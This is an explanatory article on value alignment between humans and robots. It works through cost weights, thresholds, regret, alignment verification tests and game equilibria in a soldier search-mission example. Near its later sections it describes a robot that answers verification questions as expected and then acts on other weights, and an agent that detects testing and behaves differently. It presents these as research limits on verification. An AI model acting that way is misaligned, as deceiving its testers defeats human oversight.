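# Value alignment when a human and a robot weigh shared costs differently

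## Shared costs and separate weights

In research on human-robot teams, value alignment means bringing a robot's goals into line with those of the person it works with. The two can agree on what counts as a loss and still be misaligned. For example, a patient and a rehabilitation robot may both count pain today and strength next month, but choose different exercises because the patient gives the pain more weight. Researchers describe such disagreements using a shared list of costs and separate weights for the human and the robot.

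*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a soldier who searches a town for hidden threats, one site after another. At each site the soldier can send in an armoured robot first, which takes time, or enter at once, which risks an injury. A drone scans the site beforehand and reports the probability of a threat. A third machine, the recommender, then advises the soldier which option to take, and the soldier decides. In what follows, "the robot" means the recommender, because it has goals of its own and the armoured robot is only equipment.

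### The weighted sum and the threshold

Health lost and time lost are the mission's cost features, meaning measurable kinds of loss that both agents recognise. In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, meeting a threat without protection costs 10 units of health, and using the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. Each agent multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

total cost = w × health loss + (1 − w) × time loss

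Let p be the probability of a threat. Entering at once costs 10 units of health with probability p, so its expected total is 10pw. Sending the armoured robot costs 10 units of time for certain, a total of 10(1 − w). The armoured robot is the cheaper choice when 10pw exceeds 10(1 − w), which gives a simple rule:

use the armoured robot if p > (1 − w)/w

Suppose w is 0.7 for the human and 0.6 for the robot. The human's threshold is then 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the robot's is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Both would skip the armour at a site with p = 0.2 and use it at one with p = 0.9. When p is between 0.43 and 0.67, the human wants the armour and the robot advises against it.

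The weights determine how much time a unit of health is worth. At w = 0.7, it is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, units of time. An injury is therefore worth about 23 units of time, and a 43 percent chance of one balances the 10 units of time that the armour adds. At w = 0.6, an injury is worth only 15 units of time, so the chance has to be higher. An agent with w below 0.5 has a threshold above 1, so it would never send the armoured robot, even into a site where a threat was certain.

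*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning in reverse to test weights that other researchers had chosen. It takes published reward functions for self-driving cars (a reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed) and calculates the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. For all nine functions that allowed the calculation, that rate was at least as high as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The comparison is unfair to one function, which came from a racing game, but it is hard to believe that anybody wanted the trade-offs in the other eight, which may not be apparent from the weights alone.

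### From one site to a whole mission

A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation, such as "use the armoured robot whenever p is above 0.43". The standard model for choices made in sequence is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, the starting conditions, and a discount on later rewards. In the search mission, the state could be just the current site and its threat reading. Bhat and colleagues instead use the soldier's trust in the recommender, because in their model trust affects whether the soldier takes the advice.

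When there are several cost features, each step produces a vector of costs. Averaging over everything that might happen gives the policy's expected feature costs, one number per feature. For example, suppose a mission has three sites, with threat probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The human's policy sends the armoured robot to the second and third sites. This leaves a 0.2 chance of losing 10 units of health and uses 20 units of time, so the expected feature costs are (2, 20). The robot's policy sends it only to the third site, so the expected feature costs are (7, 10).

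| Sites that get the armoured robot | Expected health loss | Expected time loss | Human's total (w = 0.7) | Robot's total (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| p = 0.8 | 7 | 10 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| p = 0.5 and 0.8 | 2 | 20 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| All three | 0 | 30 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

The two middle columns are the same for both agents. Only the weights differ, which is why a different policy ranks first in each of the last two columns.

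Three sites allow eight policies, and the four missing from the table are wasteful. For instance, sending the armour only to the safest site gives (13, 10), which is worse on health than (7, 10) and no better on time. The four policies in the table are all Pareto optimal as Luo and Pappas (2026) define it in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every cost and strictly better on one.

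The same idea applies to the totals of two parties. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes one party better off without making the other worse off. When both agents put some weight on every feature, this test is stricter than the test on features. Using no armour passes the test on features because no policy is faster, but it fails the test on totals. Both agents would rather send armour to the most dangerous site, which lowers the human's total from 10.5 to 7.9 and the robot's from 9.0 to 8.2. Using armour everywhere fails for the same reason. Of the eight policies, only the human's favourite and the robot's favourite pass, and they differ only at the site with p = 0.5.

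This structure holds beyond the example. Luo and Pappas prove that, for long-run average costs and a finite number of states, the achievable cost vectors form a solid with flat faces. Its corners come from deterministic policies, and neighbouring corners come from policies that differ in exactly one state. Every Pareto-optimal corner comes from a policy that is optimal for some set of positive weights. In their own application, deciding when a sensor should use energy to transmit, the policies at the corners of the Pareto front are again threshold rules.

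Adding up weighted costs is an assumption. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives, and it lets standard planning methods work unchanged. But it treats a second injury as exactly as bad as the first, and a soldier who is already badly hurt might not weigh them equally. Luo and Pappas give a mechanical example in which sending data more often ages the hardware more than proportionally, which no constant weight can capture.

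### Why units come before weights

Multiplying all of an agent's weights by the same positive number changes none of its choices. Weights of 7 and 3, for example, give the same threshold as 0.7 and 0.3. This is why *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (2023), which deals with routing and assigning tasks, can require the weights to sum to 1 without loss of generality. Under this convention, w describes how someone trades one cost against another, but not how strongly they feel about either. A soldier who dreads both injury and delay can have the same w as a soldier who is nearly indifferent to both.

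The meaning of a weight depends on the units of the costs. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a version of the mission for volunteers in which an unprotected encounter took away 5 points of health and the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. With those raw numbers in the weighted sum, the rule becomes p > 3(1 − w)/w. At w = 0.7 the threshold is about 1.29, which no probability can reach, so the soldier never uses the armour. To get back to 0.43, the soldier would need w = 0.875. A weight of 0.7 in one set of units and 0.875 in another can therefore express the same preference, and two agents can appear to disagree only because they use different units.

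To score the team's performance, Bhat, Shi and colleagues converted both features to percentages, of health remaining and of time remaining. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) recommends computing all the Pareto-optimal policies instead of choosing weights at the start, partly because the set does not depend on the scales of the objectives. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation already had an official value even for a statistical life, 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Using money still involves weights, because the price of a life is itself a weight that somebody had to choose.

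### Disagreements of other kinds

Weight disagreement here means that the human and the robot use the same list of cost features but give them different relative weights. Many disputes between people and robots are about something else. If the two agents accept the same expected feature costs for each option and still rank the same options differently, their weights differ.

One agent's list may lack a feature. Knox and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may accelerate and brake harshly if its reward covers progress but leaves out the passengers' experience. A missing feature has the same effect as a weight of zero, but adjusting the existing weights won't help. Somebody has to add the feature and a way to measure it. An observer can also mistake inattention for indifference. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine a person showing a robot how to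 carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. From these demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the laptop was unimportant or the person was just busy with the cup.

Much of the literature assumes a common list of costs. Merker and colleagues and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) both start from a set of candidate features, which engineers can write by hand, an algorithm can learn, or a language model can propose. The two agents also have to mean the same thing by each entry. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate this shared meaning, which they call the grounding, from each person's weights. They assume near-consensus on the grounding and wide variation in the weights.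 Assuming near-consensus seems safe for minutes and injuries, but it is much less safe for something like a passenger's comfort, because people may disagree about what to measure.

Different beliefs can also produce different choices. If both agents have w = 0.7, but the soldier puts the chance of a threat at 0.35 and the robot puts it at 0.5, the robot recommends the armour and the soldier sees no need for it. Bhat, Shi and colleagues built such a gap into their mission by giving the recommender, but not the soldier, prior information about the sites. Sharing information can close this kind of gap, though beliefs that still differ afterwards are harder to reconcile. More scanning cannot remove a difference in weights, such as 0.7 versus 0.6.

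A difference in ability can change the human's threshold without changing the weight. If the armoured robot were slower and took 20 units of time, the threshold would double to about 0.86. Designers sometimes adjust the reward to allow for differences in ability. *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) trains agents with different bodies to lift and carry objects together. For agents whose hands hang below the rim, it relaxes the distance at which a hand counts as touching it, so that shorter agents aren't penalised for their limited reach. This changes how contact is measured for those agents but leaves its importance the same.

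### Agents that count only their own effort

When two agents move something together, each may care about task error and its own effort, but not about the other's effort. It is more useful to describe this with one list of costs (task error, human effort and robot effort) than with two, giving zero weight to any cost an agent ignores. The human's weights might be (1, 1, 0) and the robot's (1, 0, 1). Both efforts belong on the list because both are measurable, and the case becomes an ordinary, though extreme, disagreement about weights.

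Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, classify physical interactions by whose error and effort each agent's cost function includes. In collaboration, each agent counts its partner's error and effort as well as its own. In a master-slave arrangement, the master counts only its own, and the slave counts only the master's needs. The slave has in effect copied the master's weights, including the zero weight on the slave's own error and effort. This removes any disagreement between them, but it also means nothing stops the slave from exhausting itself, a danger that Jarrassé and colleagues note.

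Writing a zero weight explicitly lets a designer change it gradually. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) uses an adjustable weight of this kind in a robot worn on the wrist. Its model of the human has weights on tracking error and the human's own effort, but none on the robot's effort. The robot's cost includes both efforts, with a weight proportional to 1 − λ on its own and to λ on the human's, apart from small constants that keep the calculation stable. Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore shifts the effort the robot counts from essentially its own to essentially the human's.

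An agent that puts zero weight on time has no reason to avoid sending the armoured robot into a site with no threat, so a policy that is best by its weights can still waste time for no benefit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude this case in their definition, which requires every weight to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

### Where a robot's weights come from

The soldier's weights are the soldier's own, since the soldier is the one who would get hurt. The recommender cannot be hurt and has no need to save time, so its weights have to come from another source.

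A designer usually sets the weights, often without much method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a designer who knows the right trade-offs only implicitly and has to turn intuition into numbers. A change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another, so the designer has to tune the numbers again. In the paper's user studies, people finished in about half the time, and with better results, when they could set the numbers for one environment at a time. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers behind the driving systems how they had chosen their reward functions. All eight groups that described their process had adjusted the weights or the features by trial and error until the system learned to drive acceptably. Weights chosen this way partly reflect what made the training work, so it would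 be a mistake to read them as anyone's considered view of how much a collision should count.

The designer may answer to an employer or a regulator. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake, and expect the right balance to differ between regions even for the same car. Roijers and colleagues observe that a committee or legislature may have to choose the weights, and that its members will have different preferences. They also describe a transport system whose weight for pollution is set by a market. Because the system has to buy pollution credits, it should count pollution at their current price, which changes daily.

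Weights can also come from other users' data. Bhat, Shi and colleagues ran their learning algorithm on data from earlier participants to get an "average" distribution of weights for the general population, which leaned towards saving health. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort people into groups and learn a separate set of weights for each. A robot that starts from such data applies other people's preferences to a new person, which is fine as long as the new person's preferences are similar.

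A few weights reflect the robot's physical limits. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts the robot's power consumption as a cost, along with the strain on the human who takes the object. Saving power comes closest to being an interest of the robot's own, but a person still pays for the electricity or needs the battery to last the day.

A robot's weights usually come from a principal, a person or body on whose behalf the robot acts. Who the principal is determines whether a difference in weights is a mistake. Ratner and colleagues assume that the designer is trying to write down a true reward function, so any departure from it is an error to correct. Bhat and colleagues give the human and the robot separate reward functions and treat neither as the true one. If the recommender's 0.6 was a poor guess at the soldier's 0.7, the soldier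 should correct it. If it came from a commander who needs the town searched before dark, then at the site with p = 0.5 the soldier is disagreeing with the commander.

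## When a difference in weights changes the decision

With weights of 0.7 and 0.6, the soldier and the recommender disagree about only one of the three sites, the one with a threat probability of 0.5. If that probability were 0.3, both would send the armoured robot only to the most dangerous site, and an observer could not tell from their choices that their weights differ.

### Regions of equivalent weights

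The four policies worth considering in the three-site mission can be ordered so that each has a lower expected health cost and a higher expected time cost than the one before. Moving from expected feature costs of (7, 10) to (2, 20) lowers the health cost by 5 and raises the time cost by 10, so it is worthwhile when 5w exceeds 10(1 − w), that is, when w is above 0.667. The same comparison gives thresholds of 0.556 and 0.833 for the other two moves between neighboring policies. These three thresholds divide the possible weights into four ranges.

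| Weight on health (w) | Sites that get the armoured robot | Expected feature costs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.556 | None | (15, 0) |
| 0.556 to 0.667 | p = 0.8 | (7, 10) |
| 0.667 to 0.833 | p = 0.5 and 0.8 | (2, 20) |
| Above 0.833 | All three | (0, 30) |

Agents with weights of 0.66 and 0.67 choose different policies, while agents with weights of 0.67 and 0.83 choose the same one.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, define an equivalence region as the set of all weights for which the same path is best. Their robot drives through a factory where an operator has marked one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. Each rule has a hidden weight, which is the time the robot would have to save to justify breaking it. The map has a limited number of paths, so the weights fall into a limited number of regions,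 and the robot needs to find only the right region.

A learner can therefore stop making mistakes without ever finding the exact weights. For problems with whole-number choices and a single best answer, Kitaoka (2026) proves in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* that a learner makes a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence of problems, if it corrects its estimate only after a wrong prediction.

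The regions can be seen by plotting each policy as a point, with expected health loss on one axis and expected time loss on the other. For a given w, all the points with the same total cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best policy is the last point this line touches as it slides towards the origin. A small change in the weights tilts the line slightly and usually leaves the same policy best. A different policy becomes best only after the line has become parallel to the segment joining the two policies' points.

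With more features, the same construction works in more dimensions. A policy with expected feature costs μ is best for every weight vector w with w·μ ≤ w·μ′ for each alternative μ′, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each inequality cuts the space of weights along a flat boundary, so the region of weights for which a policy is best has no holes or dents. If two robots' weights both lie in the human's region, any average of them does too.

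On a boundary, two policies tie. An agent with w exactly 2/3 is indifferent about the site with p = 0.5 and could choose at random there. Luo and Pappas show more generally that, in their setting, every point on an edge between two corners comes from a policy that randomises in a single state.

### What a disagreement costs each agent

An agent's regret measures how much worse a policy is, by that agent's own weights, than the policy it would have chosen. Let w_h and w_r be the weight vectors of the human and the robot, and let μ_h and μ_r be the expected feature costs of the policies they prefer. If the robot's policy prevails, the human's regret is

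w_h·μ_r − w_h·μ_h = w_h·(μ_r − μ_h)

If the human's policy prevails, the robot's regret is

w_r·μ_h − w_r·μ_r = −w_r·(μ_r − μ_h)

Adding the two gives

human regret + robot regret = (w_h − w_r)·(μ_r − μ_h)

At a single site with p = 0.55, the human sends the armoured robot, so μ_h is (0, 10). The robot would enter at once, so μ_r is (5.5, 0). By the human's weights, entering costs 0.7 × 5.5 = 3.85 and the armour costs 3, so the robot's choice has a regret of 0.85. By the robot's weights, the armour costs 4 and entering costs 3.3, so the human's choice has a regret of 0.70. The two regrets sum to 1.55. On the other side of the identity, the weights differ by (0.1, −0.1) and the costs by (5.5, −10), and their dot product is also 0.55 + 1 = 1.55.

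*Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) also uses the identity, for a learner that repeatedly watches somebody choose and guesses the weights behind the choices. The paper builds on 2017 work by Bärmann and colleagues. The learner can calculate its own regret, because it knows its own weights and sees what the person did. The person's regret is usually the number that matters, but the learner cannot calculate it without the true weights.

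Neither regret can be negative, since each agent's own policy is the best by its own weights. Their sum is therefore an upper limit on each. But a limit on one regret does not limit the other, as Kitaoka points out. At a site with p = 0.66, the robot would lose only 0.04 by giving way, whereas the human loses 1.62 if the robot doesn't. At p = 0.44, the human would lose 0.08 and the robot 1.36. A robot that judged the importance of a disagreement by its own regret would greatly underestimate the human's loss at the first site and overestimate it at the second.

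In the extreme case, a robot whose weights were all zero would have zero regret whatever policy it chose, because every policy would have a weighted cost of zero. Sakaue and colleagues warn that a learner can reduce its own regret to zero this way without learning anything. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 rules this out.

Multiplying all of the robot's weights by the same positive constant changes its regret but none of its choices, so the sum of the human's and the robot's regrets does not measure joint harm.

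### A mission with many sites

Suppose that the threat probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a policy uses the armour whenever p is above a threshold t. A share 1 − t of the sites then gets the armoured robot, at 10 units of time each, so the average time loss per site is 10(1 − t). The soldier enters the remaining share t at once. The average threat probability at those sites is t/2, so the average health loss per site is 10 × t × t/2, or 5t². The expected total per site is

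5wt² + 10(1 − w)(1 − t)

This total is lowest at t = (1 − w)/w, the same threshold as for a single site, as long as w is at least 0.5.

| Threshold | Expected health loss | Expected time loss | Human's total (w = 0.7) | Robot's total (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (human's) | 0.92 | 5.71 | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| 0.67 (robot's) | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.56 | 2.67 |

The agents disagree at about 24 percent of sites. Under the robot's policy the human's total rises by 0.20 per site, or about 8 percent, and under the human's policy the robot's total rises by 0.17, or about 6 percent. The difference in injuries is much larger. Over 100 sites, the robot's policy leads to about 22 injuries on average and the human's to about 9. The human's regret is small because the robot's policy also saves 238 units of time, which offsets most of the harm from the extra injuries even by the human's weights.

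For a threshold t, an agent's regret per site is 5w(t − t*)², where t* is the agent's own best threshold, so small differences cause very little regret. If the robot's weight were 0.65 instead of 0.6, its threshold would be 0.54 and the human's regret would fall from 0.20 to 0.04.

In this version of the mission, any two different weights above 0.5 lead to different policies, because some site always falls between their thresholds. Requiring the robot to choose exactly as the human would is therefore too strict, and it makes more sense to ask how much regret the human can tolerate.

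### Why distance between weights is a poor measure

In the regret identity, the difference in weights, w_h − w_r, is multiplied by the difference in outcomes. The second factor depends on the available options and can jump when the weights cross a boundary. Measuring alignment only by how close the robot's weights are to the human's ignores this factor.

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed along curves. The weights apply to two features, the length of the path and its jerkiness. The user's weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are equally far from them. On the way to one goal, the first estimate gives the user a regret of 0.08 and the second a regret of 0.52. When the goal is in a different place, the first gives a regret of 0.17 and the second gives none.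 No measure based only on the weights could capture either difference.

They then tested three planning problems: a vehicle that also had to keep its distance from people, a driving simulation, and a robot arm serving drinks. In each, they compared the angle between the user's weights and the estimated weights with the share of the achievable reward that the user would get. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45, and some correlations were negative. For one user of the vehicle, weights that matched almost perfectly by angle earned less than a quarter of the achievable reward. For other users, even poorly matched weights did nearly as well as possible. The estimates were random weights, not the output of a learning algorithm, so the correlations don't show how well the angle would predict reward for a well-trained robot whose errors are all small.

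Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that regret has no upper limit, however small the angle, unless the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. This worst case requires outcomes that can differ without limit. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) cites a result by Besbes and colleagues for outcomes that all lie within a ball of radius one half. If both weight vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, regret is at most the sine of the angle. Very close weights are therefore safe when the stakes are limited. In the search mission, where one site can take at most 10 units of health or 10 of time, weights that differ by 0.01 lead to regret of at most 0.2 at any site.

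Regret is also limited because it describes only the setting in which it was measured. In the vehicle and driving problems, the reward from a set of weights in one setting correlated only weakly with its reward in another (0.44 and 0.48 on average). For the robot arm, the correlation was 0.80. Low regret in training is therefore better evidence of low regret elsewhere for some tasks than for others, and testing in several settings is a sensible precaution.

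Several researchers have looked for a distance between reward functions that does predict behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys the main proposals. EPIC, by Gleave and colleagues, removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, then measures the correlation between what remains. A small EPIC distance guarantees a small difference in performance. The STARC metrics, by Skalse and colleagues, also guarantee that performance can differ when the distance is large. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves an upper limit on regret for a distance designed for data that cover only a few of the possible transitions between states.

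*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) argues that the choice of distance between rewards should depend on what the reward is for. If the robot will plan in one known environment, the natural measure is the loss in that environment. If the environment is still unknown, a general distance between rewards may be the best available. Measures based on decisions are harder to work with. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers how a learner can replace a series of guesses with one final guess. With a convex distance, the replacement loses nothing. With a distance based on best responses, the paper's guarantee for a deterministic method weakens by a factor equal to the number of actions.

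### Testing whether a robot's weights are acceptable

To know whether a robot will act acceptably, a person only needs to check that its weights lie in the right region, not learn their exact values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this check to a driving test, with a short set of questions that any aligned robot passes and any misaligned robot fails. They define a policy as aligned to within ε if, from every state, the human's regret is at most ε. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

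For exact alignment, every policy that is best by the robot's weights must also be best by the human's. If w is exactly 2/3, the human's policy is among the robot's best, but so is one that skips the armour at the site with p = 0.5, and the robot might choose either. If all the robot's weights are zero, every policy ties and it might do anything. To exclude such ties, the test requires each of the human's best actions to cost strictly less, by the robot's weights, than each action the human would reject.

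In the three-site mission, two questions are enough to test the robot's w. The robot should prefer an expected loss of 2 units of health to a loss of 10 units of time, which shows that its w is below 0.833. It should also prefer losing 10 units of time to losing 5 of health, which shows that its w is above 0.667. The site with p = 0.8 doesn't require another question, because a robot that would lose 10 units of time to save 5 of health would also do so to save 8. The recommender fails the second question because its w is 0.6.

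The recommender fails the test even though the human's regret over the whole mission is only 0.5. A tester who could accept a regret of 0.6 would drop the second question, keep the one about the site with p = 0.8, and pass the recommender. Brown and colleagues build approximate tests in a similar way, leaving out questions whose answers make too little difference to the human.

The number of questions depends on what the robot can report:

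| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for exact verification, with k features |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | One |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k |
| The long-run value of states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that can follow one action |
| Preferences between courses of action | A number that grows logarithmically with the accuracy required, if the questions are random |
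| Only the action it would take | No finite number is enough |

The last row applies to a robot about which the tester assumes nothing. The appendix to *Value Alignment Verification* explains that no finite series of good actions can rule out a robot that acts at random, because such a robot has some chance of picking a good action every time. The other rows rely on the strong assumptions that the robot acts optimally for some set of weights, that it shares the human's list of features, that its total is a weighted sum of those features, and that the human knows their own weights. Brown and colleagues regard the shared, weighted list as their biggest assumption.

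In experiments, the tests worked well when these assumptions held. On a small grid where a robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two preference questions were enough to verify any robot. On random grids, tests based on weights or preferences made no errors, while tests based only on actions passed some misaligned robots. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, the best tests were also fully accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72 percent accurate. This suggests that finding out what the human wants is the difficult part, although the pilot was small.

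The tests also depend on truthful answers, since a robot that gave the expected answers and then acted on other weights would pass. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related limit for tests based on observed behaviour. If an agent can detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour accordingly, a finite test cannot identify its true policy, but can only narrow the possibilities to a set of policies that all comply during the test.

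A robot that passes in one environment may fail in another. A robot with w = 0.68 answers both questions correctly for the three-site mission. If a fourth site with p = 0.45 is added, the human uses the armour there, but the robot, with a threshold of 0.47, does not. Each new environment can shrink the acceptable region. For the mission with evenly spread threats, the region contains only the human's exact weight.

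Brown and colleagues prove that testing a robot in two environments can be enough to verify that it is approximately aligned in infinitely many. The guarantee covers only environments with the same states and the same human reward. The tester also has to design both test environments and see the robot's complete policy in each, which a soldier in the field can't do, though a manufacturer with a simulator could come closer. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) takes a statistical approach. It examines whether a system that meets a sample of requirements will also meet unseen ones from the same population, but leaves open whether that population captures what people want.

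### When a feature has no weight at all

A robot that puts zero weight on health never uses the armour. In the mission with evenly spread threats, this raises the human's total from 2.36 to 3.50 per site. A robot with w = 0.5 does the same because its threshold is 1. In this mission, a robot that puts zero weight on time uses the armour everywhere, which raises the human's total only to 3.00. Leaving out a feature is an extreme disagreement about weights, but its effect in this mission is limited because a site can reduce health by at most 10 units.

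The effect can be much worse if the robot has more room to trade one thing for another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a human values, such as a video site's revenue, the quality of its content and the well-being of its users. Limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The robot's objective, or proxy, includes only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could raise its score by taking resources from that attribute and using them to increase one in the proxy.

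This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two further conditions make the human's loss as large as one likes, whichever attributes the proxy includes:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible to achieve or bad for the human.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when the benefit of improving an attribute, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks towards zero as the attribute rises. The proof for this case also requires that benefits and resource use add up across attributes, and that every improvement uses at least a minimum amount of resources. A weighted sum can satisfy the first condition if each further improvement takes more resources than the last. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences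 of Misaligned AI* (2020), gave a more critical summary of the theorem, roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. This describes the second condition fairly, but the theorem also shows that the robot will go to that part of the space, even if the human starts out in a good state and the proxy includes things the human wants.

In this model, a robot that gives an attribute even a small positive weight eventually stops sacrificing it, because the gains elsewhere shrink until they no longer justify a further loss. A robot that gives the attribute zero weight has no such stopping point. A designer who is unsure how much an attribute matters is therefore safer giving it a rough weight than leaving it out.

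*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general warning about very capable agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. It identifies conditions under which a safe objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This assumption fails when value is a weighted sum of a few known features, because a few weights then determine the value of every outcome. The warning is therefore most relevant where nobody can write down a complete list of features.

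In both papers, restricting the robot helps. Marklund and colleagues show that an imperfect objective can still do some good if the agent optimises it only weakly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every attribute omitted from the proxy at its present level, a suitable proxy rises only when the human's true utility does. They also show that the human can reliably increase true utility, up to a point, by updating the proxy at regular intervals to list the attributes that matter most then. This requires the robot to work slowly enough for the human to keep up, and to sacrifice an omitted attribute only when that benefits a listed one. Without the second condition, the robot might destroy something valuable for almost no gain, and the human can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

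## What happens when each side acts on its own weights

In the search mission, the recommender only advises, so the outcome depends on whose policy the soldier follows. But many robots act at the same time as the person, such as an exoskeleton that turns its wearer's wrist or a steering assistant that turns the wheel with the driver. The outcome then depends on both policies, and it can be worse for both agents than another outcome they could easily have reached.

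### Pushing against each other

Suppose a human and a robot share control of a machine's speed. The human pushes the speed setting by u_h and the robot by u_r, so the setting is x = u_h + u_r. The human counts delay, (1 − x)², and the robot counts risk, x². Each also counts its own squared effort.

human's cost = (1 − x)² + u_h²

robot's cost = x² + u_r²

The human wants x near 1 and the robot wants it near 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither agent gains by changing only its own policy. Here a policy is just a push. Whatever the other agent's push, the human's cost is lowest when u_h = 1 − x and the robot's is lowest when u_r = −x. Adding the two conditions gives x = 1 − 2x, so x = 1/3, with the human pushing up by 2/3 and the robot pushing down by 1/3.

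Most of this effort is wasted. If each agent pushed up by 1/6, x would still be 1/3, but the human's cost would fall from 0.89 to 0.47 and the robot's from 0.22 to 0.14. The Nash equilibrium is therefore not Pareto-optimal. But the lower-cost arrangement is unstable, because either agent can reduce its own cost by deviating from it. If the robot keeps pushing up by 1/6, the human can cut its cost from 0.47 to 0.35 by pushing harder. If the human keeps pushing up by 1/6, the robot can cut its cost from 0.14 to 0.01 by pushing slightly down.

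The two agents can reach the equilibrium without knowing each other's weights. Suppose they take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last push. The human starts by pushing 0.5 while the robot is still. The robot replies with −0.25, the human with 0.625, the robot with −0.31 and the human with 0.66. Each is only correcting for the other, but both push harder each turn until they settle at 2/3 for the human and −1/3 for the robot.

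The human would have been better off with the robot switched off. Acting alone, the human pushes 0.5 and has a cost of 0.50. By joining in, the robot raises the human's cost by 0.39 and lowers its own by only 0.03.

### Leading and following

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one agent leads by committing to an action and the other follows with its best reply, which the leader predicts and takes into account. If the human leads, the robot will cancel half of any push, since its best reply is u_r = −u_h/2. Pushing hard therefore achieves too little for the effort, and the human pushes by only 0.4. If the robot leads, it pushes down by 0.2 and the human replies with 0.6.

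| Arrangement | Human's push | Robot's push | x | Human's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot switched off | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Human leads | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Robot leads | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Equal pushes of 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

The leader never does worse than in this Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its Nash push. In this example the follower gains even more than the leader because the leader pushes less, so each agent would prefer to follow. In some games with different costs, the leader gains and the follower loses.

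A leader can do much better by committing to a whole policy instead of a single push. Suppose the robot commits to cancelling every push exactly, so that u_r = −u_h. The setting then stays at 0 whatever the human does. Pushing would only add to the human's cost, so a human who responds perfectly rationally at every step never pushes. The robot never has to push either, and its cost falls to 0 while the human's rises to 1. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

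*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments, with 20 people each, that together produced all three kinds of equilibrium. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height was the participant's cost, and it depended on both their own action and the action of a machine with a different cost. Participants could not see the machine's action.

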